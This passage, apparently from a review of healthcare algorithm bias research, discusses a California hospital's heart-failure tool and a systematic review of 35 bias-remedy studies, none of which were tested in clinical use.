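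Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* comes closer to measuring effects on patients. It describes a California hospital that introduced a tool for heart-failure care and tracked outcomes both overall and for its Black patients. The hospital reports a 6% reduction in deaths overall, and its readmission rate fell while rates at many similar hospitals rose. The hospital's representative is confident that the tool caused the improvement but acknowledges that only a randomised trial could make this certain. Other changes in care could explain part of the improvement.

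Gadhoumi and colleagues found no study that had tested a bias remedy in clinical use. All 35 studies analysed past records. In 86% of them, the researchers reported that their method had reduced bias, but each study used its own definition of success. The review also lists the care management study as having no effect, although changing that algorithm's label reduced the measured bias by 84%, so the review's classifications are not always reliable.

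The review covers research only up to November 2022, so a later trial may exist. But none of the studies in this section ran a trial to measure whether a remedy changed which groups of patients received treatment.
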